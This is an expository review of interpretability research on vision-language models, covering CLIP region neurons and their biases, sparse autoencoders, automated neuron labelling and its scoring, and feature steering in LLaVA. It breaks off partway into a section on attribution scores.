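Region neurons differ greatly in scope. One responds to things associated with the Northern Hemisphere, such as bears, moose, coniferous forest and the whole northern third of a world map. Others respond to continents, single countries or parts of countries, such as the US West Coast.

These neurons form a rough hierarchy, but a broad neuron often doesn't fire when a narrower one covers the content. The general United States neuron mostly doesn't fire for the names of American cities, and a narrower neuron, such as the West Coast one, fires instead. The label "United States" is therefore misleading, because someone who tested the neuron with "Los Angeles" might conclude that it is unrelated to the country. The Europe neuron, by contrast, fires for the names of European cities.

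*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a similar effect in sparse autoencoders and explains how it arises. In a toy experiment, a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of three specific features in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one unit for each. When one specific feature occurred only with the general one, its unit also represented the general feature in those cases, and the general unit no longer fired. This happens because training penalises activity, and one active unit incurs a smaller penalty than two.

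CLIP's training has no such penalty, so this may not be why the United States neuron does not activate. The comparison still suggests a test, which is to raise the West Coast neuron's activation. If that neuron has absorbed "United States", the image should then match the caption "a photo taken in the United States" more closely.

Which regions have their own neuron also varies between versions of CLIP. Every version has an Australia neuron, but some have none for the United Kingdom. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain this fully. Goh and colleagues suggest that a neuron forms less consistently when a larger category can take its place. In versions without a UK neuron, Britain seems to be grouped with Europe. Australia is harder to regroup because it is both a country and a continent. The number of Africa neurons also varies, from one in some versions to several in others.

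### The Africa neurons

RN50x4 has neurons for three regions within Africa, although the researchers had feared that a model trained on English captions would treat the continent as one place. It still represents Africa in less detail than many Western countries. The team estimates that about 4% of regional neurons deal with Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Since there are roughly 100 regional neurons, 4% is three or four neurons, and one disputed label would change the figure noticeably. CLIP may still be able to tell African countries apart, because it can represent a country with a combination of neurons.

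The neurons sometimes reflected things the researchers didn't know. An image generated to excite the South African neuron contained the text "Imbewu", which turned out to be the name of a South African television drama. The researchers suspected that the other African neurons differed in interesting ways but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to describe how.

They labelled more than 400 images blind across the whole activation range of one of the three neurons, as they had for the Trump neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national signs, including maps, website domain endings, mobile phone companies and television networks. Medium activations were mostly about ethnicity. This was the first neuron they had studied closely whose subject changed so distinctly between medium and strong activations.

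The researchers tentatively explain the neuron as something like a measure of evidence. Any photograph of a person gives some indication of ethnicity, which is weak evidence about the region. Flags are much rarer but are strong evidence. As a made-up example, suppose a certain flag is 100 times as common in pictures from the region as in other pictures, and a certain facial appearance is five times as common. If activation followed the natural logarithm of these ratios, the flag would produce 4.6 and the face 1.6, so one underlying quantity could produce both parts of the range. This explanation favours interpreting a region as a place, because it treats every cue as evidence about where the picture comes from.

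Someone who looked only at the images that activate this neuron most strongly would label it "African national symbols" and miss what usually activates it. The number of images falls roughly exponentially as activation rises. If it drops tenfold with every five standard deviations, there are 100 times as many images between 5 and 10 standard deviations as between 15 and 20. Most of the images that activate the neuron would then be in the range where ethnicity dominates, and many may have no link to Africa beyond the appearance of the people in them. A good test would be whether the neuron responds to a photograph of a Black family in Chicago.

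The neuron's name is also questionable. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa neuron in the text, but their caption for the plot of its activations says it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. The caption also lists people of African descent among the things that activate it most, whereas the text places ethnicity in the middle of the range. Chris Olah wrote the section on region neurons and Nick Cammarata made the plots, so the two descriptions may come from different people. The figure might also show a different neuron from the one in the text. The finding about strong and medium activations doesn't depend on the name, but any claim about which part of Africa the neuron covers does.

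The mismatch matters for how the team explains the images that pushed the neuron furthest below zero, many of which showed handguns and military vehicles. In the caption, the team suggests that CLIP may have learned that weapons don't go with Ghana, because the country scores well on the Global Peace Index, a ranking of countries by peacefulness. This explanation can only work if the neuron is mainly about Ghana. Alternatively, captions on photographs of weapons may simply tend to mention other places.

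### Secondarily regional neurons

Many other neurons respond mainly to something that isn't a region but also fire weakly for part of a world map. Goh and colleagues call them "secondarily regional". A neuron for cold fires for the Arctic, one for entrepreneurship fires for California, and one for immigration fires for Latin America. The terrorism neuron fires for the Middle East and also responds to written words such as "Islam".

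Weak responses to a map are easy to overinterpret, since a neuron may be reacting to a colour or an outline that happens to be in one place. The team advises checking that the neuron fires for the same region on several different maps, which guards against quirks of a single map, and that it responds to the names of countries or cities there, which doesn't involve maps. The response to "Islam" doesn't by itself satisfy the second check, because the word names a religion, not a place.

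If the responses are reliable, they are evidence of bias in what CLIP has learned. A blank map of the Middle East shows no violence, so the link to terrorism must come from the pictures and captions in the training data. The cold neuron's response to the Arctic presumably comes from the same source. Training can reinforce any association that helps match pictures with captions, whether it is a fact about climate or a prejudice about people.

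A link inside a neuron doesn't show that the link affects CLIP's output, but another of the team's experiments comes closer to showing this. The researchers worked out which image neurons would most improve a picture's match with phrases such as "I am feeling pressured". For "pressured", these included a neuron for Asian culture, so CLIP may rate a picture with Asian content as a better match for the word than a similar picture without it. To check the method, the team gave CLIP a blank image and raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion they illustrated, which improved the match with the emotion word. It is unclear whether the Asian culture neuron was the top one for "pressured".

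The Africa case suggests a less obvious bias. CLIP has separate neurons for age and gender, but its region neurons tend to represent ethnicity, so a system that uses these to sort pictures by place may partly be sorting by people's appearance.

### Geographic units in later work

The closest later parallel comes from sparse features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on a transformer version of CLIP. One feature fires for the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another fires for the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest, but not for other European landmarks. The images that don't activate them show that the features don't just respond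 to flags or to South America, but there are few such images, and the researchers picked them by hand.

Stevens and colleagues then looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The best candidate fired for the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. This suggests that CLIP groups images by region because it was trained with captions, although one unsuccessful search is weak evidence that DINOv2 has no such feature.

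A comparison of whole models supports the idea. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) fitted linear models to predict a photograph's latitude and longitude from an encoder's internal vectors, and scored them by R², the share of variation that the predictions explain. On landmarks, an encoder with 300 million parameters trained on images and their captions reached 0.70. DINO encoders trained on the same images without captions reached 0.26 at the same size and 0.56 with 7 billion parameters. Images alone therefore provide some geographic information, but captions help a great deal. For photographs of signs and text, only the vectors from models trained with language predicted location to any notable degree, so some of the geographic information in those vectors probably comes from text in the photographs.

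Locatelli and colleagues needed about 40% of the entries in these vectors to get nearly the best result, so location was not confined to a few entries. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 4%, because predicting coordinates is harder than recognising Canada, and the entries aren't the same units as CLIP's region neurons. The result does make it unlikely that region neurons hold all of CLIP's geographic knowledge. Still, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) found individual neurons in text-only language models that track the true locations of places.

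Locatelli and colleagues also tried to change the location a model gives for a landmark without changing which landmark it names. They took the entries most useful for predicting location in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that writes answers, and replaced their values for one picture with those for another. In one case the model then said the Step Pyramid was in Rome, but across 208 pairs of pictures, at most 11% of the answers kept the landmark's name and gave the new location. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the scoring required exact names. Still, if these entries represented location separately from the landmark, the swap should have worked far more often.

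CLIP is also poor at telling nearby places apart. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested it on street photographs from eight areas of Greater Los Angeles, all of which a West Coast neuron would presumably cover. Unmodified CLIP assigned 39% to the right area, and a classifier trained on its image vectors did no better. Retraining the encoder raised accuracy to between 76% and 82%. In one retrained version, painting out vegetation changed 7.9% of the predictions and painting out the sky changed 5.7%, compared with 1.8% for text and 1.9% for vehicles. The surroundings seem to matter more than text here, but vegetation and sky may also fill more of a picture. About 80% of the test photographs came from within 50 metres of a training location, so the retrained models may partly have memorised particular streets.

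Researchers have also looked for neurons in language decoders that respond selectively to cultures, as in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

### Units that receive only coordinates

A location encoder takes only a latitude and longitude as input, with no image, and returns a vector that describes the place. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of three such encoders. To interpret a feature, they looked at pictures taken at the locations where it was most active.

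Some features picked out similar scenes within one region, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin or desert in Australia, while others picked out unrelated scenes within one region. One of these was active at places in the Middle East where people had photographed a wedding canopy and a dance, and another covered both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. Betti and colleagues call this second kind of feature regional and polysemantic.

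These examples come from Climplicit, an encoder that learned from climate data and never received a photograph, so its features respond to places and cannot respond to weddings or dancing. The pictures show what people happened to photograph in those places, so "polysemantic" seems the wrong word for the features. The "rainforest" feature may likewise respond to one stretch of South America, where satellite pictures all look much alike, rather than to rainforest in general. CLIP, by contrast, receives only the picture and has to infer the place. A location encoder therefore shows that a pure context unit can look from outside like a mixture of scenes, because only their location connects them.

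The regional look of such features may also owe less to learning than it seems, because a feature can look specific just by being rarely active. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a random baseline on vectors computed from satellite images. In one autoencoder, they fixed the features' directions at random and trained only the part that decides which features are active. Of its features, 89% matched at most one of 20 kinds of land cover, compared with 88% for a fully trained autoencoder. The random features also varied over similar distances on the ground. Betti and colleagues chose their examples from the ten features that scored highest for either visual similarity or geographic concentration, and full training gave only a slight advantage on those scores.

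CLIP's region neurons don't come from a sparse autoencoder, so this criticism doesn't apply to them directly, but they lack a comparable baseline. Goh and colleagues had the impression that single neurons were easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, but they didn't publish how many random combinations would pass their test for a region.

Benson and colleagues also had trouble separating a concept from its context. Three of their features were active mainly on woody vegetation. For one, 80% of the patches that activated it most were in tropical rainforest climates, and for another, 91% were in subarctic or continental ones. The features seem to represent types of forest, but each is also active mainly in one part of the world. Benson and colleagues concluded that field data would be needed to tell whether the features distinguish kinds of vegetation or mainly regions.

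## Automated descriptions of neurons and sparse features

Labelling images by hand, as Nick Cammarata did for a few CLIP neurons, is too slow for a whole model. The language decoder of LLaVA-1.5 7B alone has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. Researchers who want to cover all of them use other models to write the labels.

### Describing, predicting and scoring

Early automatic methods for image models described neurons by choosing from existing labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces these methods back to Network Dissection, which relies on images with labelled concepts and so can't find a concept nobody has labelled. A later method, MILAN, trained a small network to write descriptions of the inputs that activate a neuron most.

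In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* added a way to test such descriptions. GPT-4 reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a short description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron will fire at each token of a text. The last step compares the predictions with the real activations, usually by their Pearson correlation:

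r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the real activation at position i, pᵢ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average. The score is 1 when predictions and activations rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The same calculation works for image patches. Suppose a picture has five patches: two show a church, one shows the houses beside it, and two show sky. A neuron's activations are 10 and 8 at the church, 2 at the houses and 0 at the sky. The label "church" predicts activity only at the church patches and scores 0.97. The label "village buildings" also predicts activity at the houses and scores 0.78, which would look good if no one had tried "church". In a close-up without houses, the two labels make the same predictions and get the same score.

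OpenAI scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a small language model. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A neuron may respond to too many things for a short description to cover, or to something people have no word for. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar texts because it only describes a correlation.

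### Sorting the neurons of LLaVA

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, extended this method to a decoder that receives both image patches and words. They ran about 23,000 image-text pairs from LLaVA's own training data through the model. Each pair contained an everyday photograph from the COCO collection and a detailed description of it. For each neuron, they kept the 50 pairs that activated it most strongly.

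They then sorted these pairs by the neuron's activations, on a scale from 0 to 10. A pair meets the image condition if the activation exceeds 2 on more than four patches, and the text condition if it exceeds 3 on more than two tokens. A pair that meets only the image condition is visual, one that meets only the text condition is text, one that meets both is multimodal, and one that meets neither is unknown. The neuron's probability of being each type is the share of its 50 pairs in that category. For example, a neuron with 30 multimodal, 15 visual and 5 unknown pairs has a 60% probability of being multimodal.

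Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second model, InternVL 2.5. The table gives the share of neurons whose probability for a type exceeds 80%, and the average score of the descriptions for 800 high-confidence neurons of each type.

| | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InternVL 2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined | 352,256 | 458,752 |
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
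| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Description score, visual | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| Description score, text | 0.240 | 0.194 |
| Description score, multimodal | 0.235 | 0.185 |

About 69% of the neurons in each model don't clearly belong to any type. If every LLaVA neuron is assigned its most probable type, text neurons are the most common, and the other three types are about equally frequent.

The thresholds matter for the word hypothesis because a neuron that responds to only one word may be counted as unknown. A neuron that fires only at the word "church" may be active at one or two tokens in a description, which is too few for the text condition. LLaVA splits "doughnuts" into four tokens, so one mention of that word could be enough to meet the condition. Xu and colleagues suggest that unknown neurons respond weakly and may be redundant. But if 10 on their scale stands for the neuron's own maximum,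 as it does when they generate descriptions, some unknown neurons may respond strongly in very few places.

Unknown neurons also contribute to LLaVA's accuracy. Removing the most clearly unknown ones, 14.6% of the total, lowered its accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of neurons at random instead lowered it to 54.3%.

For each type, the researchers checked which layers contained the roughly 10,000 neurons with the highest probability for it. In both models, visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers, while multimodal neurons were more common in the late ones. This would make sense if the decoder first processes pictures and words separately and then combines them. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) instead selected the neurons that contributed most when the model received an image trigger or a text trigger,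 and found LLaVA's modality-specific neurons mainly in deeper layers. Both results can be right, since a neuron can be very active but contribute little to the answer.

### The doughnut neuron

One multimodal neuron is active at the patches of a photograph that show a large stack of pink frosted doughnuts and at the word "doughnuts" in the accompanying description. Xu and colleagues saw this agreement between image and text in most of the multimodal neurons they inspected, and they take it as a sign that such neurons represent the same concept in both.

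The agreement could also arise because the text in every pair in the dataset describes the picture, so a picture of doughnuts nearly always comes with the word "doughnuts". For example, a neuron might respond to round, glazed things in pictures and to any dessert word in text. Its top pairs would include many doughnut photographs, and the active words in their descriptions would include "doughnuts". Someone who looked at those pairs would see a single concept, even though the neuron responds to different things in pictures and in text.

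Attention could also explain this. By the time the decoder processes the word "doughnuts", attention could have copied information from the image patches to that position. The neuron might be responding to the picture at both the patches and the word, and the word would only mark where the model is using that part of the picture.

Mismatched pairs of images and text could distinguish these explanations. If a photograph of a church is paired with a text about doughnuts, a neuron for the shared concept of a doughnut should fire at the word "doughnut" but not at the image patches. A neuron that depends on visual information should fire at neither. Xu and colleagues used only matched pairs, so their result shows that the neuron responds at both kinds of position, but not why.

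Some of their other examples are harder to read as a single concept. One neuron fires for zebras in images and for "walking", "running", "interacting" and "standing" in text. The researchers interpret this as an abstract state shared by image and text. But descriptions of zebras almost always mention what they are doing, so the neuron could instead respond to animals in images and verbs in text. The researchers count another multimodal neuron as polysemantic because it responds to both doughnuts and carrots. They acknowledge that this judgement can depend on the label, since "airplane" and "airport" are two concepts, or one if the label is "aviation".

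### How the explainer affects the label

To describe a neuron, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o five of its top pairs. They included the activation at each token and altered each picture to make the most active patches the easiest to see. This alteration can change the description from a context to a concept. For one neuron, GPT-4o's description was "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when it was given five unaltered photographs of indoor scenes, and "things related to lamps" when it was given the altered versions.

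*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes two common ways of marking the active regions of a picture: covering the inactive patches or laying a heatmap over the picture. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that heatmaps typically raised a measure of description quality by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But marking the regions also encourages the explainer to name an object, such as a lamp, rather than the room it is in, because the room fills the whole picture and is mostly hidden when the inactive patches are covered.

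Xu and colleagues' method for scoring descriptions also favours objects. GPT-4o couldn't reliably locate things in an image, so they used Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names. They predicted an activation of 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. This works well for "lamp", but the outline for "indoor setting" could reasonably include the entire picture, which would make all the predictions the same and leave the correlation undefined. A correct context label may therefore score worse than a label for an object that often occurs in that context.

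The scores in the table are low even for concept labels. A correlation of 0.240 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and 0.160 for less than 3%. For visual neurons in LLaVA, descriptions based on five random pairs scored 0.140, so using the top pairs helped only a little. The three visual neurons that Xu and colleagues illustrate most fully score between 0.31 and 0.66 on the pictures shown, well above the average. The outlines are crude, and a better way of predicting activations might raise all these figures. For now, though, the typical automatic label for a LLaVA neuron does very little to predict where in a picture the neuron will fire.

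### Sparse autoencoders

No one-line label fits a neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots, unless the label is very broad. Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with units that may be easier to describe. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector x from one layer of a model, turns it into a longer list of activations f, and uses these to rebuild the original vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b))

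x̂ = W_dec · f + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a learned offset. Each entry of f is a sparse feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how much that matters.

The penalty can separate mixed responses. Suppose one neuron fires for doughnuts and carrots, and another fires for doughnuts and lamps. A doughnut produces the vector (1, 1), a carrot (1, 0) and a lamp (0, 1). An autoencoder with only a carrot feature and a lamp feature could rebuild the doughnut by activating both at 1, for a total activity of 2. A separate doughnut feature, with a direction of length 1 halfway between the other two, would need an activity of only √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours giving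 doughnuts their own feature, even though no neuron fires only for doughnuts. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had activations that correlated with the feature's by more than 0.3, so most features did not simply duplicate a single neuron.

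One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired for references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on activity produced by text. This avoids part of the problem with the doughnut neuron. The autoencoder never learned from pictures paired with descriptions, so it can't have created the link between them, and the model must already have represented the pictured bridge and the written one in similar directions. The photographs were selected examples, however, and the team did not report what share of features carry over from text to images.

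The Golden Gate feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges, much as the Africa neuron in CLIP responded to different things at medium and strong activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to the feature's name because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. That is a good reason to care about the strongest activations, but it doesn't make the name accurate for the weaker ones.

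### Measuring whether a unit responds to one thing

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), proposed a number for how narrowly a unit responds. They trained sparse autoencoders on several image encoders, including CLIP, and computed a monosemanticity score for each unit. First, they rescaled the unit's activations so that its lowest value over a set of images became 0 and its highest became 1. They then took all pairs of different images and averaged the similarity of each pair, weighted by the product of the two activations:

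MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

Here aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations for two images. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine of the angle between their DINOv2 vectors.

For example, a neuron might have activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of churches and 0.2 on a photograph of a village square. The church photographs have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.3 to the square. The pair of churches gets a weight of 0.8, and the pairs with the square get 0.2 and 0.16. The score is 0.58, compared with 0.7 for the churches alone. One weak response lowers the score only slightly, but thousands of them would lower it a lot.

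For CLIP, the highest score of any original neuron was 0.01, while the best sparse features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. These neurons are entries of the layer's output vector, not the feed-forward neurons that Xu and colleagues studied. Even in an autoencoder with as many features as there were original neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons.

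Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated for units that are rarely at zero. Suppose an ordinary neuron's activations run from −3 to 3, with most images near 0. Rescaling moves those images to about 0.5, so a pair of typical images gets a weight of 0.25. These pairs are so numerous that the score ends up close to the average similarity of random pictures, whatever the neuron's top images show. A sparse feature is at zero for most images, so those pairs get no weight. The score is therefore a poor test of whether the images that activate a CLIP neuron most strongly share a concept.

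Sparsity alone can also raise the score. Benson and colleagues ran a random baseline on satellite data, and its features reached 83% to 87% of the score of fully trained ones, measured from the score of a unit that is equally active everywhere. Ordinary, non-sparse dimensions scored at the level of such a unit. Nobody has published the same comparison for the CLIP features of Pach and colleagues, but a high score there may be due in good part to the feature being active on few images. A maximum of 1.00 requires images whose vectors point in almost exactly the same direction, which suggests near-duplicates.

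The score also depends on the image encoder. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), encoders that give all pictures fairly similar vectors inflate it.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people recruited online compared the top images of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. So the score tracks how uniform a set of images looks to people. The participants didn't have to say what the images had in common, and a set of village scenes can look as uniform as a set of churches.

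### Steering LLaVA through one feature

Pach and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature changes what a model writes about a picture. They inserted an autoencoder after the CLIP image encoder in LLaVA, fixed one feature at a chosen value for every image patch, and left the language decoder unchanged. Given a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA at first wrote about love and the colour white. As the researchers raised the value of a "pencil" feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils and finally became one about a pencil.

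Suppressing a feature gives more evidence about whether it represents a concept or the context in which that concept appears. In one example, LLaVA described a photograph of a laptop next to a holder full of pencils. As the value of a "laptop" feature fell, the model first called the laptop a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it, but it still described the pencil holder. If the feature had represented desks or offices in general, the description of the pencil holder should have deteriorated too. The change to "computer monitor" suggests that the feature represents what distinguishes a laptop from similar objects.

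These examples were selected, and the results across 100 features are less consistent. When the researchers raised a feature, the intended concept appeared in 48.7% of the answers. A second model judged that 42.4% of the answers both contained the concept and followed the instruction. When the researchers suppressed a feature, the concept disappeared and LLaVA still described an unrelated picture correctly in 52.5% of cases. A simpler method, based on the difference between average activations, met the same combined criteria in 35.8% of cases when raising a feature and 33.3% when suppressing one.

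The label from a feature's images can also be narrower than its effect. Raising a "golden retriever" feature sometimes made LLaVA write about dogs in general. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language decoder may not distinguish breeds as finely as the image encoder does. In that case, the label is right for what activates the feature and too specific for what the feature adds to the answer. (Other researchers label decoder neurons directly from the output words they favour, which avoids relying on images for that half of the description.)

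### Visual, textual and multimodal features

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) divided sparse features in a similar way to how Xu and colleagues had divided neurons, but used labels instead of activations. They examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features in an autoencoder trained on the 24th layer of LLaVA-NeXT 8B.

For each feature, the researchers collected the five images and the five texts with the highest average activation, and had a larger LLaVA model describe each set. If a feature had both an image description and a text description, they measured how similar the two were, using the text encoders of CLIP and a comparable model called ALIGN. They labelled the feature multimodal if both similarity scores exceeded 0.8. Otherwise, they assigned it to the modality whose description fitted its data better.

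This produced 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. The remaining 2,107, or 42%, received no usable description. Of the 249 features with descriptions from both images and texts, 223 would count as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 at 0.9. Lanza and colleagues chose 0.8 as a compromise between covering many features and requiring consistent meanings. At that threshold, 117 of the 249 are labelled "visual" or "textual", so a feature with either label may still respond to the other kind of input.

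When describing images, the larger LLaVA model also received each image's question and answer, and when describing texts it also received the images. Lanza and colleagues instructed it to rely mainly on the active regions or words. The extra material seems to have helped. Averaged over five levels of strictness, their visual descriptions matched the right images 66% of the time as measured by CLIP, compared with 25% for an earlier method. But the descriptions were based on these same images, so the result doesn't show how well they predict a feature's responses to new ones. Giving the model both images and text could also make a feature's visual and textual descriptions more alike than its responses to images and text are.

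One of their textual features, labelled "Preparation and Strategy in Sports", is active on the word "turn" in sentences about baseball players waiting for their turn at bat. The label doesn't settle whether the feature responds to the word "turn", to waiting one's turn, or to baseball. Sentences about people waiting at a bank would test whether baseball matters, and sentences about a car making a left turn would test whether the word alone activates the feature. Another textual feature fires at words such as "black" and "and" in texts about old photographs, but its label, "Black and white photography", might well lead readers to expect a visual feature.

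A low count of multimodal features also doesn't mean that a model represents pictures and words as unrelated. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image vectors and caption vectors from CLIP-type models. They matched image and text features for 65 kinds of object and found that the two features for the same object pointed in clearly different directions, with an average cosine distance of 0.511 (0 would mean the same direction). Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its input accurately therefore favours learning two doughnut features, one for pictures and one for text, even if the model relates the two.

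The design of the autoencoder also affects whether features respond to images, text or both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard autoencoders on four such models learned mostly image-only or text-only features, while a design that selects features one after another found many more that responded to both. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) studied LLaVA 1.5, whose decoder processes both images and text. For each class of object, it compared the 1% of features most active for images with the 1% most active for text, and found some overlap for most classes. This comes closer to a test for shared concepts than the doughnut neuron example, but it was exploratory and compared groups of features, not individual ones.

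### Short labels and strong examples

The instructions given to an explainer favour interpreting a neuron as responding to a concept. Xu and colleagues used a prompt that states that each neuron "looks for some particular thing", and asked for a single sentence. The prompt in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* specifies one short sentence with "no hedging". Lanza and colleagues told the explainer to answer "No visual concept" if only a few scattered spots were active. A neuron for European villages might be active at a steeple in one picture, cobblestones in the next and a cow in a third. With these instructions, the explainer may well name the most frequent object or report no concept.

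Some pipelines lose information before the explainer starts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), one model captions each patch, and the explainer receives only the captions and the activations. For example, a unit might reach 5 for a lush, grassy field and 6 for a blue sky with clouds. If the unit responded to smooth areas of colour but the captions never mentioned smoothness, the explainer could not discover this and might reasonably guess "outdoor scenery" instead.

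*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) questions whether every neuron has a single correct description, because some neurons are polysemantic and some visual patterns are hard to put into words. Allowing several descriptions per neuron is a partial remedy. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that takes inputs from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and writes a description for each group. This helps with a neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots, but it leaves out responses below the top 1%, where many of the context responses may be. *Beyond Top Activations* describes a method that divides the whole activation range into five parts and labels each part separately. For the church neuron, this might give "church" for the highest part and "village" for a lower one.

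A convincing label for the examples that most activate a neuron can still be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model. Annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated single coordinates of the model's vectors, and found one in 80% of the sets. They found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns were therefore real features of the sentences, but they were no more common for coordinates than for arbitrary directions. When the researchers took sentences from three different sources, one coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions.

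A neuron that seems to respond to doughnuts in COCO might respond to something else in medical scans or paintings. Repeating the procedure with a different set of images would be an easy way to check this. Lanza and colleagues repeated their procedure for the first 1,000 features, using questions about COCO pictures, and the number of multimodal features fell from 19 to 9.

### Context inside the activating images

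The monosemanticity score can't show whether a feature responds to an object or to its usual surroundings, because a DINOv2 vector describes the whole picture. A feature for village scenes could get a high score, and so could a feature for churches if most churches in the dataset stand in villages.

Marking the patches where a feature is active doesn't always show what activated it, because a transformer's attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced a feature's activation back through CLIP to estimate which parts of the picture had caused it. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active at a patch of bare floor. Spilled pills caused the activation, and the feature fired only when they appeared with a frowning face. A label based on the floor would be useless, and "pills" would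 leave out the face.

To check their estimates, Han and colleagues restored patches to a blank image. A feature's activation recovered much faster when they started with the patches their method ranked highest than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. In early layers, the most active patches nearly always matched the patches that caused the activation, but by layer 22, about 14% of the features peaked elsewhere. Pach and colleagues inserted their autoencoder at layer 22 of the same type of encoder to steer LLaVA.

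In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out that the label "dog" doesn't show whether a feature uses the whole animal or just a patch of fur. They compared a feature's activations in the area shared by two crops of the same image, offset by one patch. The pixels in that area are identical, so any change must come from the patches' positions in the crop or from the strip of surroundings that differs. Some features' activations stayed in place, while others moved unpredictably. When they removed features of each kind from CLIP's vectors, the results suggested that the stable ones carry local detail and the unstable ones carry information about the whole scene.

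This measures context dependence without needing a label, and it could separate two features that an explainer would both call "church". But if a feature's activation changes when the crop shifts, the test can't identify whether the feature depends on the village, the rest of the church or the patch's position in the frame. The test also uses only the five images that activate each feature most, so it misses weaker responses, such as the Golden Gate feature's responses to the rest of San Francisco.

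## Neurons found through the word they help produce

The labels in the previous section are based on the inputs that activate a neuron. Researchers can also look for neurons by starting from a word in the model's answer. If LLaVA captions a photograph "a church with a steeple", some neurons in its language decoder must have raised the score of "church", and these are natural candidates for church neurons.

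Studies that search this way first score each neuron by how much it contributed to a chosen token. They then decode the highest-scoring neurons by listing the tokens that each neuron's output weights favour, so no person or second model has to write a label.

### Two scores

Schwettmann and colleagues compute their score at the image patches. Let z be the number that enters neuron k's function σ at one patch, and let y be the score of the token that the decoder is about to write. Setting z to zero would switch the neuron off at that patch, and the fall in y would be its contribution. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every neuron at every patch, so the researchers approximate it:

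y(z) − y(0) ≈ z · ∂y/∂z

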